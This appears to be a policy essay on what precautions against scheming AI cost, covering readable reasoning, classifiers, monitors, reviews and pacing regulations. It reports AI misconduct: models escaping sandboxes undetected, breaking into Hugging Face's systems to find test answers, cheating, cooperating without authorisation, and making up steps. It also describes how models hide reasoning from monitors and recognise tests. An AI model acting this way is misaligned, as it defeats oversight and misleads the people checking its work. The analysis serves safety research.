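In an invented example, a model with 400 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and a model with 100 billion solves it in 10,000. The smaller model uses a quarter of the compute per token but five times as many tokens, so it uses 25% more compute in total, which is a tax of 25%. The tax would be zero if the smaller model used 8,000 tokens and 100% if it used 16,000.

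The longer reasoning also gives the monitor five times as much to read, and the customer may wait longer for an answer. Replacing a large model with a small one that reasons longer works only where the large model would have reasoned briefly. On the hardest problems, where the large model already writes at length, the small one may never catch up however long it reasons. The developer then loses capability, which is harder to make up for by buying more processors.

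### Designs that reason without text

Written reasoning is inefficient because each token passes only a small part of what the model has computed to the next step. Several designs avoid this. In latent reasoning, the model passes on a few of its internal states, as lists of numbers, instead of written steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) explains that this lowers running costs and removes the text that a monitor would read. A looped model sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. A diffusion model drafts a whole block of text at once and then refines it.

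Researchers often measure how much transparency such a design loses by planting a cause of the model's behavior and testing whether a monitor can find it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score of this kind. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. At least half of its successes with the hint are then due to the hint. If a monitor that reads the reasoning attributes 30% of all the successes with the hint to the hint, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6, where 1 is a perfect score.

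Some results are less worrying. Ferreira and colleagues compared written with latent reasoning on mathematics and question answering, again using reliance on hints as the test. Monitoring success depended less on whether the reasoning was written than on the type of task and how much access the monitor had to the model's internals. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that a diffusion model in Google's Gemma family was about as easy to monitor as an ordinary Gemma, although it wrote less reasoning in every test. This is possibly because the tests needed many blocks of text, which the model still wrote one after another.

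Neither result transfers easily to scheming, because a monitor looking for a planted hint has a known target that the model has no motive to hide. The dependence on access also means that outside assessors would lose more than developers if the written reasoning went away. A developer could still examine its own model's internals, but an assessor who sees only text would have very little left to examine.

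### Why the price is rising

In March 2026 OpenAI still found the reasoning of current models generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By November Wang and colleagues, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expected monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. As imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, they tracked how well it performs without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. Performance without written reasoning improves with some design changes and with lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), which developers aim for in pre-training.

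In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. No earlier model had managed problems longer than about 6 minutes this way. Watts and Sokol note that models' ability without writing had for years grown only about half as fast as their ability with it. Until Astra broke this pattern, models had to write out their reasoning for a growing share of what they could do.

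Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they anticipated. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. Improvements in this kind of control can also go unnoticed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, controls its reasoning better than any current one, and that nobody knew because the benchmark didn't exist when the model came out.

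A developer can decline to grade a model's reasoning and still build the strongest base model it knows how to build. But pre-training aims to reduce perplexity, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity reliably increases what models can do without writing. draganover asks every frontier developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has, and adds that model design may have the same effect, since Astra is reportedly a looped model. A developer determined to keep unwritten ability at its early-2026 level would have to hold back its base models, and it would fall further behind its rivals with each release.

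Monitoring only a model's actions is, at present, a poor substitute for reading its reasoning as well. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitors typically review both. In one experiment, the institute told models to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

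The model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about one in six runs overall. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all cases requiring the most complex actions. The experiment still suggests that losing the model's written reasoning would be harmful, because the remaining evidence is also getting weaker.

### A design built to be monitored

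Watts and Sokol, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose building models whose reasoning an overseer can follow. Their design shows which parts of the model are at work on each token, instead of keeping the text readable.

Many current models contain a large number of specialised sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Developers usually let the specialities emerge during training, but Watts and Sokol would assign some of them. They would label the training data by subject so that virology texts, for example, mainly train a virology module. A "commander", which passes work to the modules, would have separate experts for long-term planning, deception and avoiding detection. A monitor would watch for suspicious combinations, such as heavy use of the deception experts together with the virology module. It could alert staff, require permission for the next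 action or switch off the module.

This comes closer to detecting scheming than most filters for dangerous subjects do, because the signal includes strategy as well as knowledge. It would also produce false alarms because, as Watts and Sokol acknowledge, an honest model may use its deception experts to judge whether a web page is deceptive.

They estimate the cost by analogy. A similar method that confines knowledge to chosen parts of a model had a tax of about 6%, and they suspect theirs could come close to that. Labelling the data and adding parameters would add to the cost. But the monitor would not need a second language model to read everything, which could save some or all of the 20% overhead they cite. If both percentages held and were shares of the same total cost, the design would save money.

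Nobody has built this design yet. The paper lists five experiments, most of them on small models, and a performance gap below 10% would count as support. Related methods have worked in small models, but in a larger one, dangerous abilities might spread into the shared parts, or later training might move them there. To get the best results, a developer would have to build the design in from the start, committing an entire training run before knowing how much performance it would lose.

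### A rival that reasons more cheaply

Unless the text gives a source, the figures in this example are invented, including the rival's 20% saving. A company earns $1.5 billion a year from a model that costs $1 billion a year to run, leaving $500 million. A rival switches to unreadable reasoning, can then do the same work for $800 million, and passes the whole saving on to its customers.

If the company matches the new price and keeps its customers, it gives up $200 million a year, or 40% of its margin. If it keeps its old price, it loses the margin on every customer who leaves, and once more than 40% have left, it would have done better to match. The difference in running costs grows to $400 million if the company also pays the 20% overhead for a monitor while the rival runs none. If the rival cut its price by that full amount, the company would have to sell at a loss to match it.

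Take the simpler case of $200 million. Suppose that readable reasoning lowers a schemer's chance of causing a catastrophe that year from 20% to 15%. If the company counts only its own value of $50 billion as the loss, the break-even credence is

*p** = 0.2 / (0.05 × 50) = 8%.

A company would keep its model's reasoning readable if its credence were 25%, but would follow its rival if it were 1%. For the public, the precaution is almost certainly worth its cost. Jones values a life at $10 million, so the death of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a credence of one in 20 million would justify the precaution. If that valuation were a thousand times too high, a credence of one in 20,000 would be enough.

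The precaution becomes less worthwhile for the company as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. If reading the text lowered the danger by one percentage point instead of five, the company's break-even credence would rise from 8% to 40%, with the precaution costing the same. The public would still gain on these numbers, but only from work that stays with the company. When a customer moves to the rival, a model whose reasoning nobody can read does the same job, and the company's precaution no longer covers that work. A rule that bound both companies would stop customers from leaving because of the precaution, leaving only the cost of the extra computing.

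## Checking and holding back a finished model: Claude Mythos Preview

After training a model, a developer can still test it for longer, monitor its work or let only a few people use it. Anthropic did all three in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, which it offered to selected organisations and never to the public. The case gives a fair idea of the downsides of holding a model back, although Anthropic did so mainly because hackers might misuse it.

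### Who got access, and when

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, gives this as the main reason for restricting access and says the company's safety policy did not require the restriction. Fear of scheming played little part in the decision. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by almost every available measure, and it found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

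Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and the terms limited all of them to cybersecurity work. In early June the programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

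Everyone else waited nine weeks and then got a successor. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which is as capable as Mythos Preview in most respects but passes requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these filters lifted. It went only to the Glasswing partners at first, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported no clear timeline for wider access. The length of the wait therefore depended on what people wanted the model for, and security researchers outside the programme still had no date for access.

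Three days after the launch, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend both models. Fable 5 was back in use by early August at the latest. Anthropic did not choose the suspension, so it should not be counted against the precaution.

### What the wait cost

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the credits would buy the partners at most 800 billion output tokens. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because the list price includes its margin.

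Lost sales are harder to estimate, but a shortage of computing capacity probably limited them. Even when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic intended to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity. A company with such a shortage can sell the same processor time to users of its older models, so it loses only the difference between what the two groups of customers would pay.

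Some users lost more than that. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. If a company in this position can wait out a nine-week delay, it still saves the labour but loses nine weeks' use of the improved code. Otherwise it has to do the work by hand, and loses the two months of labour.

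The delay also had benefits. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, points out that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Every flaw that a partner repaired in those weeks made the later public release less dangerous.

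Restricting customer access, however, does very little to guard against scheming. Anthropic's own staff had been using the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists ways a misaligned model could prepare a later catastrophe: undermining safety research, planting weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or continuing to run unnoticed inside the company. A schemer could try all of these without any outside customers. Hardly any of the cost or protection from the nine weeks should therefore be attributed to precautions against scheming.

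### Filters that shortened the wait

Anthropic could release Fable 5 in June because it had better classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read a conversation and flag forbidden content. Anthropic deliberately set them to block almost all of biology at first. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

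The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, whereas holding the model back would have sent every session to an older model. If all sessions are equally valuable, users lose at least as much from one week of waiting as from 20 weeks of filtering. By 7 August Anthropic had also cut the biology interruptions by about 85%. But sessions are not equally valuable. Professional biologists and drug developers were still getting a less capable model in August, and Anthropic expects AI to do the most good in their field.

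The filters had drawbacks besides blocked answers. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days. Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker help with building frontier language models, with no notice to the user. Willison reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made these interventions visible.

The history of Anthropic's classifiers shows how far engineering can reduce such costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says these extra refusals of harmless questions would frustrate users.

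Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the improvements in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first had one classifier read each answer together with its question, which was safer but took about 50% more computation. Next they had a small classifier read every exchange and pass the most suspicious tenth to a larger one. Finally they added probes, simple formulas that detect signs of harmful content in the main model's internal states. The main model computes these states anyway, so probes need almost no extra computation.

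| Version | Computing cost (original = 1) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | 1 | 18.7 |
| Question and answer read together | 1.5 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | about 0.28 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | about 0.04 | fewest of the four |

The last version flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The researchers report a fortyfold reduction in compute relative to the second version, which used more compute than the original. Relative to the original, the reduction is about 27-fold, which would lower an overhead of 23.7% to just under 1%. This conversion is rough because the models that the classifiers protect changed in the meantime.

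These classifiers screen for knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic can define in advance. When Anthropic extended the restrictions to most of biology, false alarms became a serious nuisance again. Scheming can involve any subject, so a filter against it would have to infer what a model is trying to do, often from a long series of individually harmless steps.

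### One day of review before internal use

The precaution most directly aimed at scheming was a 24-hour delay before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, much shorter than the wait for customers. Anthropic added the delay in case the model was misaligned and acted against the company from inside its own systems. Previously, it had let staff use a new version as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough.

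During that day only a small group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and model internals ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff, checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and repeated some tests while suppressing its awareness of being tested. They found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But they noticed that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes made up steps it had not carried out.

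The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, when staff used the model for real work under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. It is fairly confident that the model was taking reckless shortcuts on its assigned tasks in these incidents and had no hidden goal. Anthropic says the review missed them mostly because time was short and the testing was not realistic enough. Very long working sessions are hard to imitate with an automated tester, a small group of users produces little variety, and a one-day deadline encourages people to look for blatant failures.

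The behaviour was also rare. If a model does something in a fraction *q* of its runs, testers need about 3/*q* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses, so testers would need at least 30,000 responses for that chance of seeing one. Clearly dishonest acts occurred in less than 0.0002%, so testers would need at least 1.5 million. Computers can generate that many, but this arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. More runs will not expose a schemer that recognises every test. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

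The complete alignment assessment took many hundreds of hours of expert time. If we guess 800 hours at $500 an hour, it cost $400,000, which is trivial for a company that can promise $100 million in credits. Each day without the model probably costs the company more than that, since Anthropic found early versions very valuable in its own work.

Whether a longer review would be worthwhile depends on how much more it would find. Take the company from the earlier example, which counts only its own value of $50 billion as the loss, and suppose that each day without the new model costs it $10 million. A schemer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a one-day review has a 1% chance of exposing it in time. The review then lowers the danger by 0.2 percentage points, and the break-even credence is

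*p** = 0.01 / (0.002 × 50) = 10%.

If a week-long review would raise the chance of exposure to 5%, the break-even credence rises to 14%, because seven times the delay gives only five times the protection. Either review is easily worthwhile when the public's far larger loss is counted. A company considering only its own losses might do better to spend the money on more realistic tests, which is roughly what Anthropic has done. It plans to repeat the one-day review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the software its staff use.

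### OpenAI's response to the July incident

OpenAI had to take precautions in a hurry. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking ability of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cheating, persistence at impossible tasks and unauthorised cooperation between models, which is alarming but does not amount to a concealed plan to gain power. Much of the response would still be the same for a scheming model, because the models were acting against instructions from inside the company.

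| What OpenAI stopped or changed | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Stopped at once, then resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Use of the research model chiefly responsible | Deactivated, with restricted access |
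| Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools | Now a standing requirement for its most capable models |

OpenAI also had another reason for the pause. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Astra had taken no part in the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI cites both events as reasons for slowing down, so the two-week pause can't be attributed to the July incident alone. Customers didn't wait long for Astra, which came out in September.

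OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first announcement of the incident that the emergency controls would slow its research. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. Their estimate excludes the engineers OpenAI moved to security work and the value of the delayed research. OpenAI chose the terms of this pause itself, whereas a government rule that slowed training would also hold back its rivals.

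The new monitoring may set work back more than the pause. It works in stages, like Anthropic's classifiers. Probes watch every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and the whole series of actions. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of processors, that leaves 1/1.2, or 83%, for the work itself. Over a year, a monitored project therefore loses as much computing as it would in a two-month stop, about four times as long as the pause.

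This is also far more than the 1% or so that Anthropic's latest classifiers seem to need. Part of the reason may be that a long record of actions takes more processing than a chat about chemistry. If so, better engineering might lower the figure, but a monitor for scheming would still need to process much more text than a filter for weapons questions.

Even if monitoring adds 20% to the cost of computing, it looks cheap compared with the incident. At that rate, the $4 million at the low end of the experts' estimate would have paid to monitor $20 million worth of computing, and $15 million would have covered $75 million worth. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' written reasoning on many frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging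 Face.

False alarms are another drawback of precautions, as they are of misuse filters. OpenAI separately paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks after the model got around restrictions in limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the monitor it then added, which can halt a session and ask the user to review it. The early version was deliberately cautious and interrupted people unnecessarily. OpenAI restored limited access and has been tuning the monitor since.

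### Expensive checks on a few tasks

Having several independent models examine every action, or giving every task to a slower, much more thoroughly vetted model, would be far too expensive. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes reserving such precautions for the small share of tasks that could determine whether a catastrophe happens.

If a share *f* of tasks gets treatment that is *k* times as expensive, and all tasks otherwise cost the same, the total cost relative to the ordinary bill is

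1 + *f*(*k* − 1).

With *k* = 100 and *f* = 0.1%, the total is 1.099, an increase of about 10%. A company that could barely afford that increase could pay 100 times as much for its most sensitive work, if that work is only 0.1% of its tasks. If 1% of tasks need the treatment, the total is 1.99, almost double.

That depends on finding the right tasks. Suppose one task in a thousand is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous tasks but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then sends about 1.09% of all tasks for the expensive treatment, more than nine in ten of them harmless, and the extra cost is 108% instead of 10%. Even a false-alarm rate that sounds low can therefore remove the whole advantage of concentrating the tax, unless a cheaper second check clears most of the flagged tasks first.

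Companies also misjudge where the danger is. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, but the models that reached Hugging Face were running in tests outside that group. No model had deceived OpenAI about which workloads were dangerous.

A schemer could make the problem worse on purpose. If the chosen tasks account for 90% of the danger from honest mistakes, and the expensive treatment removes 90% of that danger, the total falls by 81%. But a schemer that knows or guesses which tasks get the treatment can do its damage elsewhere. If only 20% of its opportunities lie in the chosen tasks, the same treatment removes only 18% of the danger. Under the decision rule, the break-even credence is then 4.5 times as high.

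Research is a particularly difficult case. The risk report on Mythos Preview considers both a model that sabotages a specific project and one that works slightly below its ability across a wide range of safety research. An expensive review of the specific project may catch the sabotage. But when the damage is spread over thousands of ordinary tasks, no single task stands out, and spending a hundred times as much on each would multiply the total cost by a hundred. The essay on concentrated safety taxes concedes that its proposal would fail if danger is spread this widely, though its author expects that it mostly isn't.

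The essay's other suggestion works better against a scheming model. Most companies protect their bank accounts by giving very few people access, rather than by guessing which employee will steal. Similarly, a developer can allow only a small group of vetted models to start training runs, edit training data or handle model weights. Other models must request permission, and each request goes through the expensive check. The developer then needs to know which permissions are dangerous, which is much easier than recognising dangerous intentions in a stream of ordinary tasks. It must also make sure that the barriers hold, and part of OpenAI's costs after July came from rebuilding barriers that had failed. A vetted model may also still act on poor research from an unvetted one.

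### Outside evaluators inside the company

People outside a company have reason to doubt its own account of these checks. After the July incident, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. Both developers made longer-lasting arrangements later in the year. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access much like that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can insist on narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

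The salaries are a minor expense. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, six cost $3 million, less than the lowest estimate for the computing in OpenAI's investigation. Giving them access is probably the greater burden, because the company's engineers have to spend time explaining systems to them, and each additional person who can see unreleased models and research could leak them. The risk of leaks could make the same arrangement more burdensome for a developer with a narrow lead than for a company with little worth copying.

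Testing a model outside the developer's own systems also carries risks. OpenAI disclosed that in July Irregular, a company that runs security tests for it, reported that a misconfigured test environment had given models access to the public internet. An evaluator who works inside the developer's systems doesn't need to build a separate environment, though the Hugging Face incident began in one of OpenAI's own environments.

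Resident evaluators also have more time. Apollo had only three days with Astra. Anthropic's specialists had one day with Mythos Preview and missed its worst behaviour, which came out over weeks of everyday use. Evaluators who stay for months can watch such use, including work that a model has no reason to suspect is a test.

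## Government rules that slow frontier development: the AI Futures Project proposals

A government rule would bind every frontier developer in the country, unlike OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in frontier capability without necessarily stopping them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August, proposes four ways to do this through domestic rules. The group, which forecasts AI development, had already published a plan for an international slowdown. It spent about a week on the domestic proposals and calls them tentative.

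The proposed rules are meant to reduce existential risk, above all the risk that AI systems permanently take control. That makes them more relevant to scheming than the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic aimed at hackers. But an AI system could also take control without hiding its aims, so only part of the rules' cost counts as a cost of precautions against scheming.

### Four rules and what each gives up

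Under the simplest rule, companies stop improving their frontier models for a time, including the models they use only in-house. A regulator could require every chip either to serve outside customers or to stand idle. The government could impose this almost at once. Customers would keep today's models but would not get better ones during the pause. In this form, the rule also stops any safety research that needs a lot of compute. Companies could weaken the pause by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could go on making existing models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project regards the rule as a stopgap until a better one is ready.

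A less drastic rule sets minimum shares of compute. In the group's example, a company must use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, and it must publish the code and results of that research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Because the company must publish the safety research, auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research, which company staff can judge far better than a regulator can. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. Companies also could not train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because either would let them pass off capability work as customer service.

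Companies would give up some secrecy, and the safety research might become less relevant because researchers may avoid experimenting with the company's best code if they then have to publish it. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5%, with exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raising it once the arrangement works. Scheming adds another difficulty, since the next models can learn about published tests unless developers keep them out of the training data.

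Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This option addresses scheming most directly, because it delays the point at which a model can sabotage research or build a successor loyal to itself. The public would also get new models before a company's researchers could use them, whereas Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. Researchers would lose access to the best models for their work. The rule could exempt safety researchers, but companies could abuse the exemption. The rule slows progress most if each model speeds up development of the next, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object to it.

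The group's preferred rule would limit the estimated risk from each company. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would require that chance to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. A company could then advance quickly when it had strong evidence of safety. It would also have a reason to choose a safer but less efficient design, such as one that keeps the model's reasoning readable. But the estimates depend on judgement, so companies would press the assessors for lower ones, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Bias in these estimates would be harder to prove than a false report from an inspector who checks how a company uses its chips.

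The 1% comes from a worked example. In it, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. The cap might lower that chance to about 40%. Spread over 18 months, a 40% chance is about 2.8% a month, or just under 1% for each of three companies. If the cap stretches the period to 30 months, keeping the total at 40% would limit each company to about 0.6% a month.

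The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% chance of AI takeover per month is an enormous risk to permit. A company that runs this risk for a year has an 11% chance of causing a takeover. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Redwood Research doubts that any regulator would knowingly permit such a high risk of takeover.

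### Hazard and safety knowledge

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has since estimated the cost of such rules in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, in shares of 50%, 5% and 45% at full speed. The model covers the 18 months of the worked example, which Gan calls the takeoff period, and the company's compute doubles every six months.

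The hazard is the chance per month that humans permanently lose control over AI, given that they haven't already. Part of the hazard is state risk, which accumulates each month that a model of a given capability exists, because the model has more chances to act against its developers. The rest is step risk, which comes from each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. A company that takes twice as long over the same advance faces the same step risk and more state risk. Slowing down can therefore do harm unless somebody uses the time to learn something.

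What they learn is safety knowledge, written *S*. It includes ways to give models good aims, to look inside them and to test them. The hazard is

(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state risk per month at the current capability, *k* is the step risk per unit of capability gained and *v* is the speed of the gain. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the present model and of every later one. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

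### Whether there is time to learn enough

A regulator who paces AI promises to keep the hazard under a ceiling and to avoid delaying progress so much that a rival takes the lead. These promises can conflict. Gan sets the ceiling at 4.9% a month for the industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and lets no milestone arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

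1. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling.
2. Bringing it down by that factor takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57.
3. With every chip working on safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take about 17 months.
4. The company has 30 months, which are the 18 it would take at full speed and the 12 the deadline allows.

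The learning would take 17 months, which fits within the 30 available, but this calculation favors the regulator because it assumes the company puts every chip into safety research, which would leave none for developing the final model. If the research were half as productive as assumed, the learning would take 34 months, and no rule could fulfill both promises.

Gan then looks for a policy that keeps both promises. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its compute for safety research and doesn't develop the model further. Its compute quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat its full-speed development with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety research. Every milestone arrives a year late. The policy keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The probability of catastrophe is 2% at the assumed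 productivity and 8% at that lower limit, compared with 75% for full speed in the standard scenario.

Customers get no services for 30 months. They lose all the value of the first two years of services but only 13% of the value of the first five, because compute and quality grow so fast that the later years are worth far more than the earlier ones. If the takeoff would have lasted 36 months at full speed, the five-year loss rises from 13% to 43%. The model leaves out the cost of funding the company for two and a half years without revenue.

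Much of the 13% loss comes from guarding against the possibility that safety research is less productive than assumed. A regulator who knew that the research was as productive as assumed could require the company to learn for seven and a half months and then give customers 39% of its compute. This would keep both promises and reduce five-year services by 4.1%, though about half of the first two years' value would still be lost. It would leave the risk at 8%, because the company would no longer do more safety work than it needed to.

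### The four options at the price of a year

The policy of learning first is Gan's own. Gan also tests versions of the four options, adjusting each to use exactly a year of delay, so the settings differ from the AI Futures Project's examples. The minimum shares leave 7.7% of compute for capability research, and the lag on research models is 21 months instead of nine. The table shows how far each rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75%, and how far it would if safety research were only a quarter as productive.

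| Rule | Assumed productivity | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 59 points | 15 points |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 55 points | 21 points |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12 points | 6 points |
| Risk cap | 10 or 11 points | risk rises by 24 or 25 |
| Older models for AI research | 7 points | risk rises by 12 |

How the compute is used matters more than the delay. The two pauses last equally long, but the one that moves research compute into safety removes more than four times as much risk. The minimum shares do best at the assumed productivity, and they leave customers about 67% of the compute, compared with 45% at full speed. Customers wait up to a year for better models, but more of the existing service is available to them in the meantime.

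The risk cap, the AI Futures Project's preferred proposal, does badly here. At full speed the hazard does not reach the ceiling until month 13, so until then the cap changes nothing and the company learns little. After that the company has to move very slowly while dangerous models already exist, and the state risk accumulates. If research is weak, this slow period lasts so long that the total danger exceeds that of full speed. A monthly ceiling also limits the total risk only loosely, since 4.9% a month for 30 months would permit a 77% chance of catastrophe.

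The AI Futures Project would answer that the slowdown should come late, when the danger is greatest and smarter models can help with safety research. It criticises fixed compute shares because they add most of their time while models are still weak. Gan's figures support this view under a different assumption, that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. The cap then lowers the risk by 65 points and the minimum shares lower it by 63. The choice between the two rules depends on how much safety research benefits from stronger models, which also affects when a month of delay is worth most.

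If safety research is less productive than expected, minimum shares expose the public to more risk because they fix the dates, while a cap lengthens the delay because it fixes the monthly hazard. The cap in Gan's standard scenario uses 12 months of the lead. If safety research were half as productive, the cap would need 25 months, and a government would probably abandon it long before then.

The table is a less fair measure of the lag on research models. In Gan's equation, the hazard depends on how capable the newest model is and how fast capability rises, but not on which model does the research. The equation therefore leaves out the benefit of keeping the newest model away from the training of its successor, which is the main reason to want the rule if that model might be scheming.

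### Taking the compute from customers or from research

Reserving a minimum share of compute for safety leaves less for other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) uses the same basic model to examine which uses should shrink. The regulator may reduce customers' services during the takeoff period by no more than 11.5%, which is worth about two months of average service. Over five years, that loss is only 0.37%, about one thirty-fifth of what customers lose under the policy of learning first.

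If customers give up all the extra compute, capability research keeps its half and no model arrives late. With a constant share for safety research, the budget raises that share from 5% to nearly 15%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The risk falls further, to 51%, if the company spends the same budget early, starting with over a third of its compute in safety research and returning to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Spending early does more because early knowledge protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and because customers lose less by giving up compute when there is little of it and models are weaker. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the same policy lowers it to 14%.

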